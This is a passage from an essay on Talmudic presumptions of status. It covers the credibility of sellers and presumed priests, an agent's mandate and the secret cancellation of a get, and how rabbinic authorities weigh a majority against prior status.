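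Maimonides was less strict about what such a person says of other people's goods. A man suspected of selling consecrated firstborn animals as ordinary meat is credible about his neighbor's meat, though not about his own, because people do not sin when only someone else would benefit. Maimonides even accepted a wicked man's word that he had slaughtered an animal properly. He thought such people still fear ritual prohibitions, though they do not fear taking money.

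Jachter and Maimonides have different risks in mind. Maimonides is concerned with lying for gain, and a man with nothing to gain has little reason to lie. His reasoning does not cover carelessness or ignorance, which can make a person wrong about his neighbor's food as easily as about his own.

Good private conduct may not be enough for a seller to be trusted. In Sefaria's *Jerusalem Talmud Demai.4.3*, Rabbi Eliezer trusts a man who tithed one kind of produce and ate it himself, but only about that kind. The Sages do not trust him even about that kind, since he might tithe his own food and still sell untithed produce to others.

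A later ruling in Sefaria's *Who and How to Trust?* also distinguishes selling from hospitality. Buyers should buy wine, meat and cheese only from someone with a reputation for keeping the law. A guest may eat what his host serves, even if he knows only that the host is a Jew. If the host is known to be lax, the guest may not rely on his word and needs someone reputable to vouch for the food.

A good reputation can even decide a question when nobody is available to answer it. If a man known to be scrupulous about tithes dies and leaves a storehouse full of produce, the produce counts as tithed, even if he brought it in on the day he died (Pesachim 9a). Sefaria's *Din de-rov adif me-chazaka* contrasts this with produce from unlearned people, which the rabbis treated as doubtfully tithed although most unlearned people did tithe.

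### The family from abroad

A family's status can rest on how its members live together. In the Mishnah at Kiddushin 79b, a man and his wife go abroad and return with children. He doesn't have to prove that the children are hers or that her lineage is sound. If she died abroad, he must prove that the children are hers, but not her lineage, because it was already accepted when they left. If he married abroad and returns with his wife and children, he must prove her lineage but not that the children are hers. If a wife he married abroad has died, he must prove both.

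It matters that the mother is alive because people can see how the children behave with her. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *80a* explains that children whom a woman raises and who treat her as their mother legally count as hers unless something indicates otherwise.

The Gemara allows courts to execute people on the basis of a presumed family relationship (Kiddushin 80a). If a couple raises a boy and a girl, and a parent and child later have sexual relations, the court can punish them for incest. The penalty is stoning for a mother and son and burning for a father and daughter. Bar Kappara reported a case of a woman who came to Jerusalem with a small boy on her shoulders. She raised him, they later had relations, and the court stoned them both. According to Hadran's *Kiddushin 80*, the court acted "not because he was definitely her son" but because he had clung to her as a child.

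This is surprising, because courts do not convict in capital cases on likelihood alone. Koppel compares the case with a foundling whose mother belongs to a large group of women, all but one of them Jewish. The foundling counts as a Jew for some purposes, but if his wife is unfaithful, a court cannot convict her of adultery, although the odds that he is Jewish may be very high. Koppel argues that a count of possible mothers decides a case but leaves it uncertain. The rabbis gave the general rule about a woman and the child she raises enough weight to remove the uncertainty.

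Avraham thinks there was no uncertainty to remove, because nobody had reason to doubt that the boy was her son. A court needs two witnesses when something has raised a doubt. This explains why a court need not investigate every defendant's birth. The explanation fits the Jerusalem case less well, because the woman was a stranger who might have adopted the child she arrived with, and an adopted boy would have clung to her in the same way. A rabbinical court in Netanya has since relied on a child's attachment in a case about proof of Jewish status, and it discussed in its judgment when a court should worry about adoption.

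### The presumed priest

Priestly status passes from father to son, and most priests have no document to prove it. A man counts as a priest because he acts as one and his community accepts him. In the Land of Israel, the evidence was that he gave the priestly blessing and received teruma at the threshing floor. In Syria and Babylonia, giving the blessing was enough (Ketubot 25a).

Rabbi Yose found a precedent in the return from the Babylonian exile. Several families claimed to be priests but could not find their names in the records, so the governor barred them from the most holy food. Rabbi Yose inferred that they could still eat teruma, as they had in exile, and remarked on how strong a presumption is (Ketubot 24b).

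A man's bare claim to be a priest carries much less weight. The Mishnah in My Jewish Learning's *Ketubot 24* describes two men of unknown lineage who each say, "I am a priest." Each is believed when he vouches for the other, but not when he speaks for himself. A man who calls himself a priest could gain food and social standing from a claim that is easy to make.

Public conduct exposes an impostor to more risk. The Gemara discusses whether giving the priestly blessing should establish a man's lineage for marriage, and compares this with eating teruma. A non-priest who eats teruma commits a sin punishable by death at the hands of Heaven, while a non-priest who gives the blessing breaks only a positive commandment. But a man can eat teruma in private, and an impostor would hardly have the nerve to bless a congregation (Ketubot 24b). Yair Bacharach, who wrote *Chavot Yair*, added that a presumed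 priest also accepts restrictions, for instance on whom he may marry.

### Impostors

These rules seem to reward a patient liar. An honest newcomer gains no status by saying he is a priest, while an impostor who gives the priestly blessing for years is legally treated as one. Two impostors could also vouch for each other on the day they arrive.

One safeguard is to accept weak evidence only for limited purposes. In a baraita quoted in OU Torah's *Kesubos*, two men who vouch for each other as priests may both eat teruma, but neither may marry a woman of good lineage. Such a marriage requires at least three men, so that each has two others to testify for him. Rashi calls this a higher standard that the rabbis set for priestly lineage. Rabbi Yehuda required two witnesses even for teruma, and the Gemara first suggests that he feared the men were trading favors.

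The Sages also feared collusion in a case about grain. Taragin describes two peddlers who come to town, each saying that his own grain is forbidden and the other's is permitted. The Sages reject their testimony because the peddlers could exchange roles in the next town, even though speaking against one's own goods usually makes a person more credible. The Gemara reconciles this ruling with the case of the two priests by supposing that the peddler is carrying his trade tools, which show that he still means to sell (Ketubot 24a).

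Rabbi Elazar required more than one witness to a man's priesthood only when someone challenged it. This rule works well where neighbors knew the man's father, but in a town where he is a stranger, the lack of a challenge is weak evidence because nobody there could have contradicted him.

A judge can also ask what a witness really saw. A man told Rabbi Ami that someone was a priest because he had read first from the Torah in the synagogue, an honor that normally goes to a priest. Rabbi Ami asked whether he might have read first because he was a great scholar. The witness answered that a Levite had read after him, as is customary when a priest reads first, and Rabbi Ami accepted the testimony (Ketubot 25b).

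The Gemara raises the concern that people who saw the families returned from exile acting as priests would accept them fully. It answers that their presumption of priestly status was weaker, since everyone could see that they were kept from eating the most holy food.

A father redeems his firstborn son by giving a priest five silver coins. Jacob Emden, an eighteenth-century German rabbi, suggested that the priest accept the coins conditionally and then return them, because a man presumed to be a priest might not be one and would risk stealing if he kept them. Moses Sofer, a leading Hungarian authority of the next generation, objected that if anyone pressed the priest to agree to this, the redemption would be invalid.

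## Whether an agent did the task and still has the mandate

Jewish law lets a person act through an agent, whose act generally counts as the sender's own. While the two are apart, the sender does not know whether the agent has done the job, and the agent does not know whether the sender has changed his mind.

When a sender wonders whether his agent did the task, the relevant presumption is a behavioral one, that an agent carries out his errand. It usually conflicts with the presumption that a prior status continues, because the task was still undone when the agent set out. An agent who assumes he still has his authority is relying on the presumption that a prior status continues.

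### The food and the elephant

On the Sabbath a Jew may walk only about a kilometer beyond his town. If he wants to go farther in one direction, he can have food, called an eruv, left at a spot on the way before the Sabbath begins. That spot then counts as his residence for the day, and he measures the distance from there. Whoever places the eruv must be competent and accept the rule.

A baraita in Hadran's *Eruvin 31* considers a man who sends the food for an eruv with a trained elephant or a monkey. The eruv is invalid if the animal just leaves the food at the right place, but valid if the man has told someone to receive it from the animal. My Jewish Learning's *Eruvin 31* explains that anyone can carry the food because carrying it has no legal effect, whereas setting it down does.

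The Gemara raises two concerns. The first is that the elephant might never arrive, and Rav Chisda answers that the sender stands and watches until it does. The second is that the other person might then fail to take the food, which the sender is too far away to see. Rav Yechiel answers that an agent is presumed to perform his errand, so the sender may rely on him without watching.

Later authorities disagreed about how much the sender must see. According to the Dafyomi Advancement Forum's *The Chazakah That a Shali'ach Fulfils His Mission*, Joseph Karo's code, the *Shulchan Aruch*, requires the sender to see the agent take the food, and presumes only that the agent then puts it in place. *Bi'ur Halachah*, a modern commentary on the code, raises a difficulty with this, because the Gemara used the presumption to answer the worry that the agent never took the food.

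### Rav Nachman and Rav Sheshet

The Sabbath boundary is a rabbinic rule, and Rav Nachman relied on the presumption only for rules of that kind. For Torah law, he thought the sender must know that the agent has acted. Rav Sheshet relied on the presumption for both kinds of law. Hadran's *Eruvin 32* gives Rav Sheshet's three proofs and Rav Nachman's replies.

Rav Sheshet's first proof comes from the Torah's ban on eating the new crop until the priests bring the omer, a grain offering, on the second day of Passover. People far from Jerusalem cannot know when this has happened, but the Mishnah lets them eat from midday on. Rav Sheshet took the priests to be the people's agents, so people could presume they had done their job. Rav Nachman pointed out that the Mishnah's own reason is that the court is not lazy about the omer, which may not be true of an ordinary agent.

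In another version of the debate, Rav Nachman cites this Mishnah as proof for his own side. Rav Sheshet replies that it shows only a difference in speed, since the court will have finished by midday and an ordinary agent by the end of the day.

The next proof concerns a woman who had given birth. She could not eat sacrificial food until the priests had brought her offering, usually a pair of doves or pigeons. The Steinsaltz Center's *Eiruvin 32a-b* (2013) explains that she put the money for the birds into a collection box in the Temple. She then immersed and could eat at nightfall, without anyone telling her that the birds had been offered. Rav Nachman replied that the priests' court never left the Temple until it had spent all the money in the box.

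In the last proof, the owner of a fig tree tells someone to fill a particular basket with his figs. If the owner is a *chaver*, a person scrupulous about tithes, Rabbi Yehuda HaNasi allows the figs to be eaten without further tithing, since the owner must have set aside tithes for them from other produce. His father, Rabban Shimon ben Gamliel, disagrees, because one should take tithes from produce lying next to the produce they cover, and a *chaver* would follow that rule. Rabbi Yehuda HaNasi thinks a *chaver* would rather commit the small offense of breaking it than cause an unlearned person to eat untithed food.

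Rav Sheshet inferred that father and son disagreed only about the small offense, and that both would trust the owner as a kind of agent for the person eating. Rav Nachman answered that they trusted him because he was a *chaver*, who does not let untithed produce out of his hands. *Mishneh LaMelekh* later also objected that this proof shows little about Torah law, because the duty to tithe figs is rabbinic.

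Rav Nachman's replies are good, because each of the three cases has an unusually reliable agent. But they leave open whether an ordinary messenger deserves the same trust.

*Mishneh LaMelekh* explains why Rav Nachman needed a presumption for rabbinic law even though rabbinic doubts are decided leniently. The lenient rule applies to doubts that have already arisen, and a person may not create one on purpose to benefit from it. The presumption lets him send the agent in the first place.

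### The lost get and the unnamed bride

Another passage limits the presumption when it would establish a divorce. In Hadran's *Gittin 64*, a husband and the agent to whom he gave a get agree that it was meant for a divorce. The wife says the agent gave it to her and she then lost it. Rabbi Yochanan holds that she cannot be treated as divorced without two witnesses.

The Gemara looks for a reason to believe one of them. The agent no longer has the get, so he lacks the credibility of someone holding the document. The husband says only that he handed it over, not that he divorced her. A wife would not normally have the nerve to tell her husband falsely that he had divorced her, but here the men's statements support her story and make it easier for her to lie.

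The Gemara then asks why nobody presumes that the agent delivered the get. Rabbi Yitzchak had used that presumption in a case where a man told his agent to betroth a woman for him, without saying which woman, and the agent died before reporting back. The man may not marry anyone, because the agent presumably did betroth someone, and any other woman he married might be that woman's sister, mother or daughter. The Gemara answers that the presumption applies when it makes the ruling stricter, but not when it makes it more lenient.

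Hadran's *Nazir 12* attributes the ruling about the unnamed bride to Rabbi Yochanan. Resh Lakish objected that if a bird set aside for a sacrifice flies away, other people may still buy birds for their own sacrifices, although any of them could be the missing one. Rabbi Yochanan replied that a bird has no fixed place, while a woman has a home to which she returns. When something is in a fixed place, rabbis treat the doubt as even and do not follow the majority, as with meat bought in one of the ten butcher shops.

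Rava added that the man may marry a woman with no mother, sister, daughter or other close female relative whom the agent could have betrothed. A sister who was married when the man appointed the agent does not prevent the marriage, even if she has since divorced, because people appoint agents only for what they could do themselves at that moment. OU Torah's *1,507. An Agent Who Dies* explains that Maimonides included these exceptions in his code.

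Newman (2015), in *Nazir 9*, summarizes Tosafot's objection to the ban that, by the same reasoning, no man could marry, since his bride might be the woman the agent betrothed. Tosafot answered that most women would be permitted to everyone, including the sender, but the rabbis barred him alone as a penalty for carelessly failing to name a woman.

To see how small the risk is, suppose the agent was equally likely to choose any of 10,000 unmarried women, and the man now wants to marry a woman with three unmarried close relatives among them. Even if the agent did betroth someone, the chance that it was one of those three relatives is only 3 in 10,000.

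Tosafot also doubted that the presumption fully applies here, because the woman the agent approached might have refused. They thought the rabbis would not have imposed the penalty without the presumption, but on their account the ruling is poor evidence that the rabbis treated the betrothal as a fact.

### An agent who knows that someone is relying on him

Early authorities had to decide between Rav Nachman and Rav Sheshet, and Rabbenu Tam followed Rav Nachman. He cited the lost get and Chullin 12a, where Rav Dimi bar Yosef asked Rav Nachman about two errands. Rav Nachman ruled that a man who sent an agent to slaughter an animal and later finds it slaughtered may rely on the slaughter, but a man who sent an agent to separate teruma and finds it separated may not rely on the separation.

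In the text on Sefaria, Rav Dimi objected that the presumption should cover either both errands or neither. Rav Nachman answered that it covers neither, since a stranger might have overheard the request and done the job. Ohr Somayach's *Chullin 12* explains that a stranger can slaughter the animal without being appointed, but only the owner or his agent can separate the owner's produce. Rav Nachman could also assume that the stranger knew how to slaughter, since most people who do it are competent.

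The Ri and the Rosh thought these cases were consistent with Rav Sheshet's view because, on their reading, he relied on the presumption only when the agent knows that his failure would lead the sender to sin. A man who promises to place an eruv knows that the sender will walk out on the Sabbath trusting him. A man who fails to slaughter an animal leaves it alive for its owner to see, and an agent who fails to deliver a get does not lead the wife to think that she is divorced. The agents in these last two cases therefore have less reason to be careful.

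The possible stranger is a problem for this account, since an owner who finds teruma separated might eat untithed food. The Ri replied that an agent doesn't think about strangers who might overhear. Meir of Rothenburg also followed Rav Sheshet and set the same condition, that the agent's failure would lead someone into sin.

The condition fits Rav Sheshet's proofs well. If the priests neglected the omer or the new mother's birds, or the owner neglected his figs, somebody would eat forbidden food. The condition also gives a reason to trust the agent, which the presumption alone does not. But that reason holds only if the agent understands what depends on him and has accepted the job. The *Mishnah Berurah*, another commentary on Karo's code, applies the presumption only to an agent who explicitly promised to do the task. An early commentary on AlHaTorah, an online library, likewise mentions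 that the man who was to meet the elephant had agreed to it.

*Mishneh LaMelekh* did not apply the presumption to errands that depend on someone else's cooperation. For example, a Jew can avoid the law of the firstborn for an animal's offspring by selling a share in the animal to a non-Jew. If he sends an agent to make the sale, he cannot presume that it happened, because the agent may not have found a buyer. *Mishneh LaMelekh* was also reluctant to be lenient in Torah law at all, since Maimonides and several other early authorities were not. The *Mishnah Berurah* records both opinions.

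### Cancelling a get in secret

For the agent, the question is whether he still has a mandate. People now ask the same question about permissions given to software. The main rabbinic case is again the get. Torah In Motion's *Living in Sin* notes that most Talmudic discussions of delivering a get involve the husband's agent.

Hadran's *Gittin 32* gives the Mishnah's rules for cancelling a get (Gittin 4:1-2). A husband who has sent a get can cancel it before it reaches his wife by telling either her or the agent, in person or through another agent. Once she has it, he can no longer cancel it, even if he had been trying to find the agent the whole time, because the wish alone does not cancel it.

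The husband's wording also matters. "It is void" works, because it can mean that the get should become void from now on. "It is not a get" does not, because it only describes the document, and wrongly. By the same logic, saying that it shall be pottery works, but saying that it is pottery does not. On Rav Nachman's view, which is the accepted one, the husband cancels only the agent's authority. He can still use the same document later, since speech can undo an appointment made by speech but cannot undo a physical object. Sefaria's text of *Jerusalem Talmud Kiddushin.4.8* gives Rabbi Yochanan's general rule that a person can cancel an agency by words alone.

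At one time, the husband could speak those words before a court wherever he was, without having to tell the agent or the wife. The agent would then deliver the get, and both would wrongly believe that she was divorced. In the first century, Rabban Gamliel the Elder forbade this *mipnei tikkun ha-olam*, "for the betterment of the world," which the Posen Library's *Mishnah Gittin* translates as "to prevent abuses."

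### Two kinds of harm

Hadran's *Gittin 33* records a disagreement about which harm he had in mind. Rabbi Yochanan said the concern was for children. A woman who did not know that her get was void might remarry, and her children by the second man would be *mamzerim*, the offspring of a forbidden union, who may not marry most other Jews. Resh Lakish said the concern was that women would be left as agunot, unable to remarry.

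The Gemara connects this to the size of the court. Bankier, in *Tikun Olam in Gittin*, explains that for Rav Nachman the Mishnah's "court" meant only two people. News of what happens before two people does not spread, so the wife would remarry without knowing that the get is void. Rav Sheshet required three people, which is enough for the news to spread, so the wife hears that the get is void and does not remarry.

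Because a husband could cancel secretly, a woman who trusted her get risked her children's status, while one who did not trust it could not remarry, even if her husband had cancelled nothing. The agent could not prevent this by being careful, because he had no way of finding out whether the husband had cancelled.

### Who has to tell whom

The reform required the husband, who is the only one certain to know that he has changed his mind, to notify either the agent or the wife. The agent does not have to go back and ask. If the husband tells only the wife, the agent may not know yet when he delivers the get, but she will not be misled by it.

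Suppose a husband gives an agent a get on Monday, cancels it before two friends on Wednesday, and the agent delivers it on Friday. Before the reform, the couple would still have been married. The rabbis disagreed about whether this was still true after the reform. Rabbi Yehuda HaNasi held that the cancellation broke the rule but was still valid. Rabban Shimon ben Gamliel held that it was invalid, and asked what power a court has if people can ignore its enactments.

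Under Torah law the cancellation was valid and the woman was still married, so his view needs some explanation. The Gemara answers that every man betroths a woman subject to the Sages' consent, and that they annul his betrothal retroactively if he defies them. Ravina objected that this works if he betrothed her with money, which the Sages could declare was not his, but not if he betrothed her by intercourse. The reply is that the Sages declared the intercourse promiscuous.

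According to one report, Rabbi Yehuda HaNasi acted on his own view but reversed himself when Rabbi Perata asked him the same question about the power of the court. Rava nonetheless reported in Rav Nachman's name that the law follows Rabbi Yehuda HaNasi's original view.

According to Rabban Shimon ben Gamliel, if neither the agent nor the wife has heard of a cancellation, there has not been one. Rabbi Yehuda HaNasi holds that the agent may have lost his authority even then, but only if the husband has broken the rule.

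The two also disagreed about a husband who tells ten people to write a get and then dismisses some of them. Rabbi Yehuda HaNasi allowed this. On one explanation, he thought the others kept their authority, so a get they wrote would be valid. Rabban Shimon ben Gamliel required the husband to dismiss all ten together. He may have feared that dismissing some would cancel the authority of the rest, who would write the get without knowing they had lost it. Another explanation is that a man must undo before ten people what he did before ten.

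Agents could also take advantage of the duty to notify them. Rabbi Yoshiya of Usha once forced a husband to authorize a get, then told five elders to hide while they wrote it so that the husband could not find them and cancel it. The Gemara points out that hiding would be useless if he could cancel without notifying them.

Rabban Gamliel's ban was not a general rule for agents. The reasons given for it concern marriage, and the power to annul a marriage backs it up. Abaye did compare an agent carrying a gift to one carrying a get, but his point was that the sender can withdraw either one until it arrives.

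A mandate can also end without being cancelled. The husband may die, though the agent presumes that he is still alive. The agent may also depart from his instructions, for instance by selling the sender's goods too cheaply. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Culmination of Shaliach* reports that most early authorities thought this ended his authority automatically, while Ra'avad, a twelfth-century critic of Maimonides, let the sender accept or reject what the agent had done.

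## When a majority points against the prior status

The presumption that an agent carries out his errand goes against the prior status of the task. The same conflict arises whenever general experience suggests a change that nobody saw. The Gemara examines it through a case in the Mishnah (Taharot 3:8). Someone finds a small child beside a batch of ritually pure dough, and the child has a piece of dough in his hand. If he is impure and touched the batch, the batch becomes impure. Rabbi Meir rules that the batch is pure, but the Sages rule it impure because small children handle things.

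The Gemara explains both rulings (Kiddushin 80a). Most children handle dough within their reach, but a minority do not, and the dough's last known status was pure. The Sages disregard the minority completely, so the majority is weighed against the prior status alone and prevails. Rabbi Meir adds the minority to the prior status, and the two together weaken the majority.

The early authorities disagreed about what is in doubt. The Steinsaltz Center's *Niddah Daf 18a* prints their comments beside the same passage. Rashi thought that most children poke around in rubbish heaps, where dead creeping animals can make them impure. On his reading, the dough in the child's hand proves that he touched the batch, and the doubt is whether he was impure. Rabbenu Tam held that the child is certainly impure, because menstruating women hug and kiss him, and that the doubt is whether he touched the batch,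 since someone may have handed him the piece. In Rabbenu Tam's favor, Tosafot cite the Tosefta, a companion collection to the Mishnah, in which Rabbi Yose asks whether the child could reach the dough. The Tosefta also treats a child as pure if his mother left him dirty and found him just as she left him, presumably because nobody would have hugged him.

### Impure, but not to be burned

The ruling also matters if the dough is teruma, because priests must burn impure teruma but may not destroy pure teruma. Resh Lakish, in the name of Rabbi Oshaya, said that they burn this dough. Rabbi Yochanan said that even the Sages would not burn it on this basis. In his view, the priests set it aside and neither eat nor burn it. Maimonides agreed with Rabbi Yochanan, according to Sefaria's *Mishneh Torah, Other Sources of Defilement*.

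This caution is surprising because it comes just after the ruling that a court may execute a mother and son on the basis of a presumed relationship. Yeshivat Har Etzion asks how a presumption could be enough for an execution but not for burning dough. It suggests that Rabbi Yochanan took Rabbi Meir's opinion into account and would not destroy something that might be pure.

Yet Rabbi Yochanan did allow burning based on a majority in another case. Someone finds pieces of an animal in dough in a house where creeping animals and frogs live. A dead creeping animal of the listed kinds makes food impure, but a dead frog does not. If most of the animals in the house are of the impure kinds, the priests burn the dough.

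Dafyomi.co.il's *Different Types of "Rov"* gives two explanations of the difference. Rashi's is that the animals are there in the house, while the habits of children are known from general experience. Ritva, a Spanish authority of the 13th and 14th centuries, explained that something certainly touched the dough in the house, which had already weakened its presumption of purity, whereas the child may not have touched the dough at all. This explanation fits only Rabbenu Tam's reading, since on Rashi's the child certainly touched it.

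Rabbenu Tam gave a different explanation, based on the rule that a doubtful case of impurity is ruled pure if the person involved is too young to be questioned about it. He thought that the habit of children falls short of a full majority. Against the dough's prior status it creates only an even doubt, so by Torah law the dough would be pure. The rabbis treated the habit as a full majority because it resembles one, and declared the dough impure, but they did not have it burned.

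Of these explanations, Rabbenu Tam's best explains why the dough is impure and yet not to be burned. But on his reading, the case is weaker evidence for the rule that the Gemara draws from it, because in Torah law the majority would not have overridden the prior status.

### How far the general rule reaches

Other cases also support the rule that a majority prevails over prior status. Rava would not presume that a husband who was dying when last seen is still alive. People may also rely on a majority to eat something that would otherwise be forbidden. In the Niddah passage, a woman miscarries into a river and does not know whether the fetus was fully formed. Rabbi Yehoshua ben Levi has her bring the offering of a woman who has given birth, and the priests eat the bird, because most pregnant women bear fully formed children. A priest kills such a bird by nipping its neck, so its meat would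 be forbidden if she owed no offering.

Even the Sages do not always disregard the minority. In some towns, most men send a woman gifts before betrothing her, but a few send them afterward. The Gemara takes seriously the possibility that a woman there who has received gifts is already betrothed. Ritva, cited in the Shalom Hartman Institute's *Strategies for Navigating Uncertainty*, explains that most children grow up fertile by nature, whereas any man may choose to do as the few do. A check is also required when the minority is common enough, as with animals that have a punctured lung.

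### Rabbi Meir's joined minority

Rava used Rabbi Meir's method to explain a Mishnah about a widow (Yevamot 119a-b). A childless man goes abroad with one of his two wives, and the wife at home hears that he has died. If the other wife has borne him a child, both widows may marry anyone except his brother; otherwise, the levirate bond ties them to the brother. A mistake either way breaks Torah law. Under the Mishnah, the widow at home may marry neither the brother nor anyone else until she learns whether the other wife is pregnant.

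The Gemara asks why she may not marry a stranger, since most women conceive and bear children. It suggests that the Sages follow a majority only when it is present and countable. But the Sages let a boy and girl enter a levirate marriage because most children grow up fertile, and nobody can count that majority. The Gemara therefore attributes the Mishnah to Rabbi Meir, who takes minorities into account.

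This creates a problem with the Mishnah's next clause, in which the dead husband had no brother and his mother is abroad. His widow need not worry that her mother-in-law has had another son, who would bind her to a levirate marriage. The objection, as translated in the *Babylonian Talmud*, is that some pregnancies end in miscarriage and half of all births are girls, so only a minority of pregnancies produce sons, and Rabbi Meir should worry about that minority too.

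Rava's answer depends on which way the prior status points. In the first clause, the widow's husband was childless and had a brother, so her prior status binds her to the brother, while the fact that most women bear children would free her. Adding the minority who miscarry to her prior status makes the two sides even, or "half and half" in Sefaria's translation. In the second clause, both her prior status and the majority free her. The chance of a son is then "a minority of a minority," which even Rabbi Meir ignores.

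Rava treats a minority as a single consideration, whatever its size, so his reasoning is not arithmetic. If 20 women in 100 miscarried and 80 bore children, the prior status would have to count for another 60 women to make the sides even. If 40 miscarried, it would have to count for only 20. Rava gives the same answer in both cases.

Rashi explains the dough similarly, saying that the two considerations favoring purity outweigh the one favoring impurity. By that reasoning, the widow should marry her brother-in-law, yet Rava calls her case even. Tosafot answers this discrepancy by saying that the dough is also an even doubt, and that Rabbi Meir declares it pure only because the child is too young to be questioned. If an adult had been standing by the dough in a private house, Rabbi Meir would presumably have declared it impure.

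Akiva Eiger, a leading authority around 1800, raised another difficulty that arises on Rashi's reading. The child was once pure too, so Rabbi Meir could have joined the minority to the child's own prior status without considering the dough. *Ayelet HaShachar*, a modern commentary, replies that this argument would make every child who came before a court count as pure, although most children are impure. The dough's prior status conflicts less directly with the majority, because the majority is about children.

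An even doubt leaves the widow waiting. Ze'iri allows her to go through chalitza after nine months, since it frees her if there is no child and is unnecessary if there is one. Rabbi Chanina makes her wait for news even then. A woman who has gone through chalitza may not marry a priest, so if a child turned up, the court would have to announce that her ceremony had been void. Someone who had seen the ceremony but missed the announcement might later conclude that a priest may marry a woman who has gone through chalitza.

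### Majorities that someone can count

Tosafot limited Rabbi Meir's method to majorities known from general experience. Even in his view, a majority counted among things present, such as nine kosher shops out of ten, defeats prior status. According to Dafyomi.co.il, Tosafot reasoned that Rabbi Meir could hardly have disagreed, since the Torah says to follow the majority (Exodus 23:2), and noted that no source reports a dispute between him and the Sages over the shops. Rabinovitch (1969) finds that Rabbi Meir also accepts an uncounted majority when it is overwhelming, as with the court scribes who know the law.

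The distinction and Rabbi Yochanan's ruling about the animals in the house, as Rashi explains it, both suggest that counted majorities are stronger. But the execution of the mother and son rests on general experience, and a court would never convict on a count of possible mothers. Aryeh Leib Heller, the eighteenth-century author of *Shev Shemateta*, explained this by arguing that a majority from general experience rests on reasoning and can count as certain. He held that people follow a counted majority because the Torah commands it, even though the doubt remains.

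### Koppel's three levels

Koppel argues that neither kind of majority is always stronger. He sorts decision rules by what they do to a doubt, using terms he credits to Shimon Shkop in *Probabilistic Foundations of Rabbinic Methods for Resolving Uncertainty* (2017).

| Level | Effect on the doubt | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification (*birur*) | Removes it, so that people act as if they knew | A woman is the mother of the child she raises |
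| Resolution (*hakhra'a*) | Decides the case while the doubt remains | Meat found in the street where nine of ten shops are kosher |
| Default (*hanhaga*) | Breaks a tie when there is no better rule | Prior status |

A counted majority is on the middle level, whether it is 51 percent or 99 percent. A majority from general experience can be on any level, because rabbis decide its weight. Prior status is always on the lowest level. Writers use these terms differently, and Chaim of Volozhin, a student of the Vilna Gaon, observed that the word "chazaka" occurs in all three senses. That is why the Gemara can call the habit of children a chazaka while explaining it as a majority.

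A status settled by majority holds even when the results look strange. Gabbay and Koppel (2011), in *Uncertainty Rules in Talmudic Reasoning*, describe three identical pieces of meat, one of them not kosher. The majority makes each piece permitted, and the Rosh let one person eat all three, although one is certainly forbidden. In their similar hypothetical example, 5 percent of cows have a hidden defect that makes their milk forbidden. The pooled milk of a large herd almost certainly exceeds the usual limit for forbidden milk, about one part in 61. Most commentators still permit it, because the majority has already settled the status of each cow.

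The ranking explains Rabbi Meir's position well. He puts most majorities from general experience on the same level as defaults, so they can cancel a prior status but not override it. This leaves the widow's status evenly in doubt. A counted majority is one level higher, so it overrides the prior status. The Sages give majorities from general experience more weight, so they disregard the minority.

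Rabbi Yochanan's ruling about the child is harder to classify. If the habit of children is on the middle level, priests should burn the dough, as they do when most of the animals in the house are impure kinds. If the habit is only a default, it should cancel the dough's prior status without making the dough impure. Rabbenu Tam's account solves this by treating the habit as a default and adding a rabbinic decree, but then the decree explains much of the ruling.

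A second difficulty comes from the principle that a doubt does not override a certainty, which Rav Chisda used about the notched knife. Resh Lakish argued that if an idol is found broken, its owner has probably renounced it and others may use it. Rabbi Yochanan answered that it was certainly an idol and only possibly renounced (Avodah Zarah 41b). Tosafot observe that renunciation is more likely here, so the prior status prevails over a likelihood. Koppel follows Osher Weiss, a contemporary rabbi, in replying that a likelihood counts as a majority only if it comes from a recognized class of cases. Nobody had established a rule about the owners of broken idols, so the likelihood of renunciation was only a hunch. The reply is reasonable but hard to test, because unless someone can say in advance which classes are recognized, any majority that fails to override a prior status can be called a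 hunch afterward.

Disputes over money are the hardest to explain. The person who holds the money generally wins even against a majority, so Koppel has to treat possession as more than a default. Rabban Gamliel, however, put the presumption about a woman's body above her husband's possession. If bodily status is an ordinary prior status, the three rules form a circle: a majority outweighs bodily status, bodily status outweighs possession, and possession outweighs a majority. Koppel mentions two ways to avoid this. *Penei Yehoshua*, an eighteenth-century commentary, argues that in Rabban Gamliel's view bodily status is also more than a default. Alternatively, the rule about money may be narrower than it sounds. The Gemara applies it only twice, and both cases could be saying only that usual market behavior does not show what the parties to a particular sale intended.

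### A hundred doughs

In an invented example, priests have 100 batches of teruma dough, each found beside an impure child. The children touched 80 of the batches, but nobody can tell which. Following the majority is more accurate here, because calling every batch impure is wrong for 20 batches, while following prior status and calling every batch pure is wrong for 80.

The priests also have to do something with the dough, and here there are three choices.

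| What they do with all 100 | Impure dough eaten | Pure dough burned | Pure dough left unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat it | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Burn it | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Set it aside | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Setting the dough aside avoids both prohibited results, but it means storing 100 batches that nobody may use. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm of burning one pure batch, *b*, and the harm of keeping one batch in storage, *h*. Burning everything does 20*b* of harm, and storing everything does 100*h*. Holding back is therefore better if burning a pure batch is more than five times as bad as storing a batch. If the children had touched 99 of the 100, burning a pure batch would have to be more than 100 times as bad. So the priests can believe that a batch is probably impure, refuse to eat it, and still have good reason not to burn it.

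Stored dough can also be used if better evidence arrives. Suppose that in five of the 20 harmless cases, an adult later says he gave the child the piece from another batch. The priests can then eat the dough in those five cases, which they couldn't do if it had been burned. This advantage lasts only a day or two before the dough spoils, but it would last much longer with oil or grain.

But the harm a mistake would do does not explain where Rabbi Yochanan drew his line. If Rashi and Koppel are right about counted majorities, he would burn the dough in the house even if only 51 percent of the animals there were of the impure kinds. The priests would then burn pure dough almost half the time, far more often than in the case of the children. It also cannot explain the case of the mother and son, since an execution is as irreversible as burning and a mistake is far worse.

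## When one must check before relying on a presumption

Priests who set doubtful dough aside may get better evidence later, but often the evidence is already available and nobody has looked for it. Later authorities hold that anyone who can settle a doubt should do so, and they trace this principle to a passage about a rented house.

### The rented house

On the evening that begins the fourteenth of Nisan, the day before Passover, Jews search their homes for leaven by lamplight. In Pesachim 4a (Sefaria), Rav Nachman bar Yitzchak is asked whether a house rented out during that day counts as searched if the tenant does not know whether the owner searched it. The Gemara explains that the owner is away and cannot be asked, so the question is whether to trouble the tenant to search.

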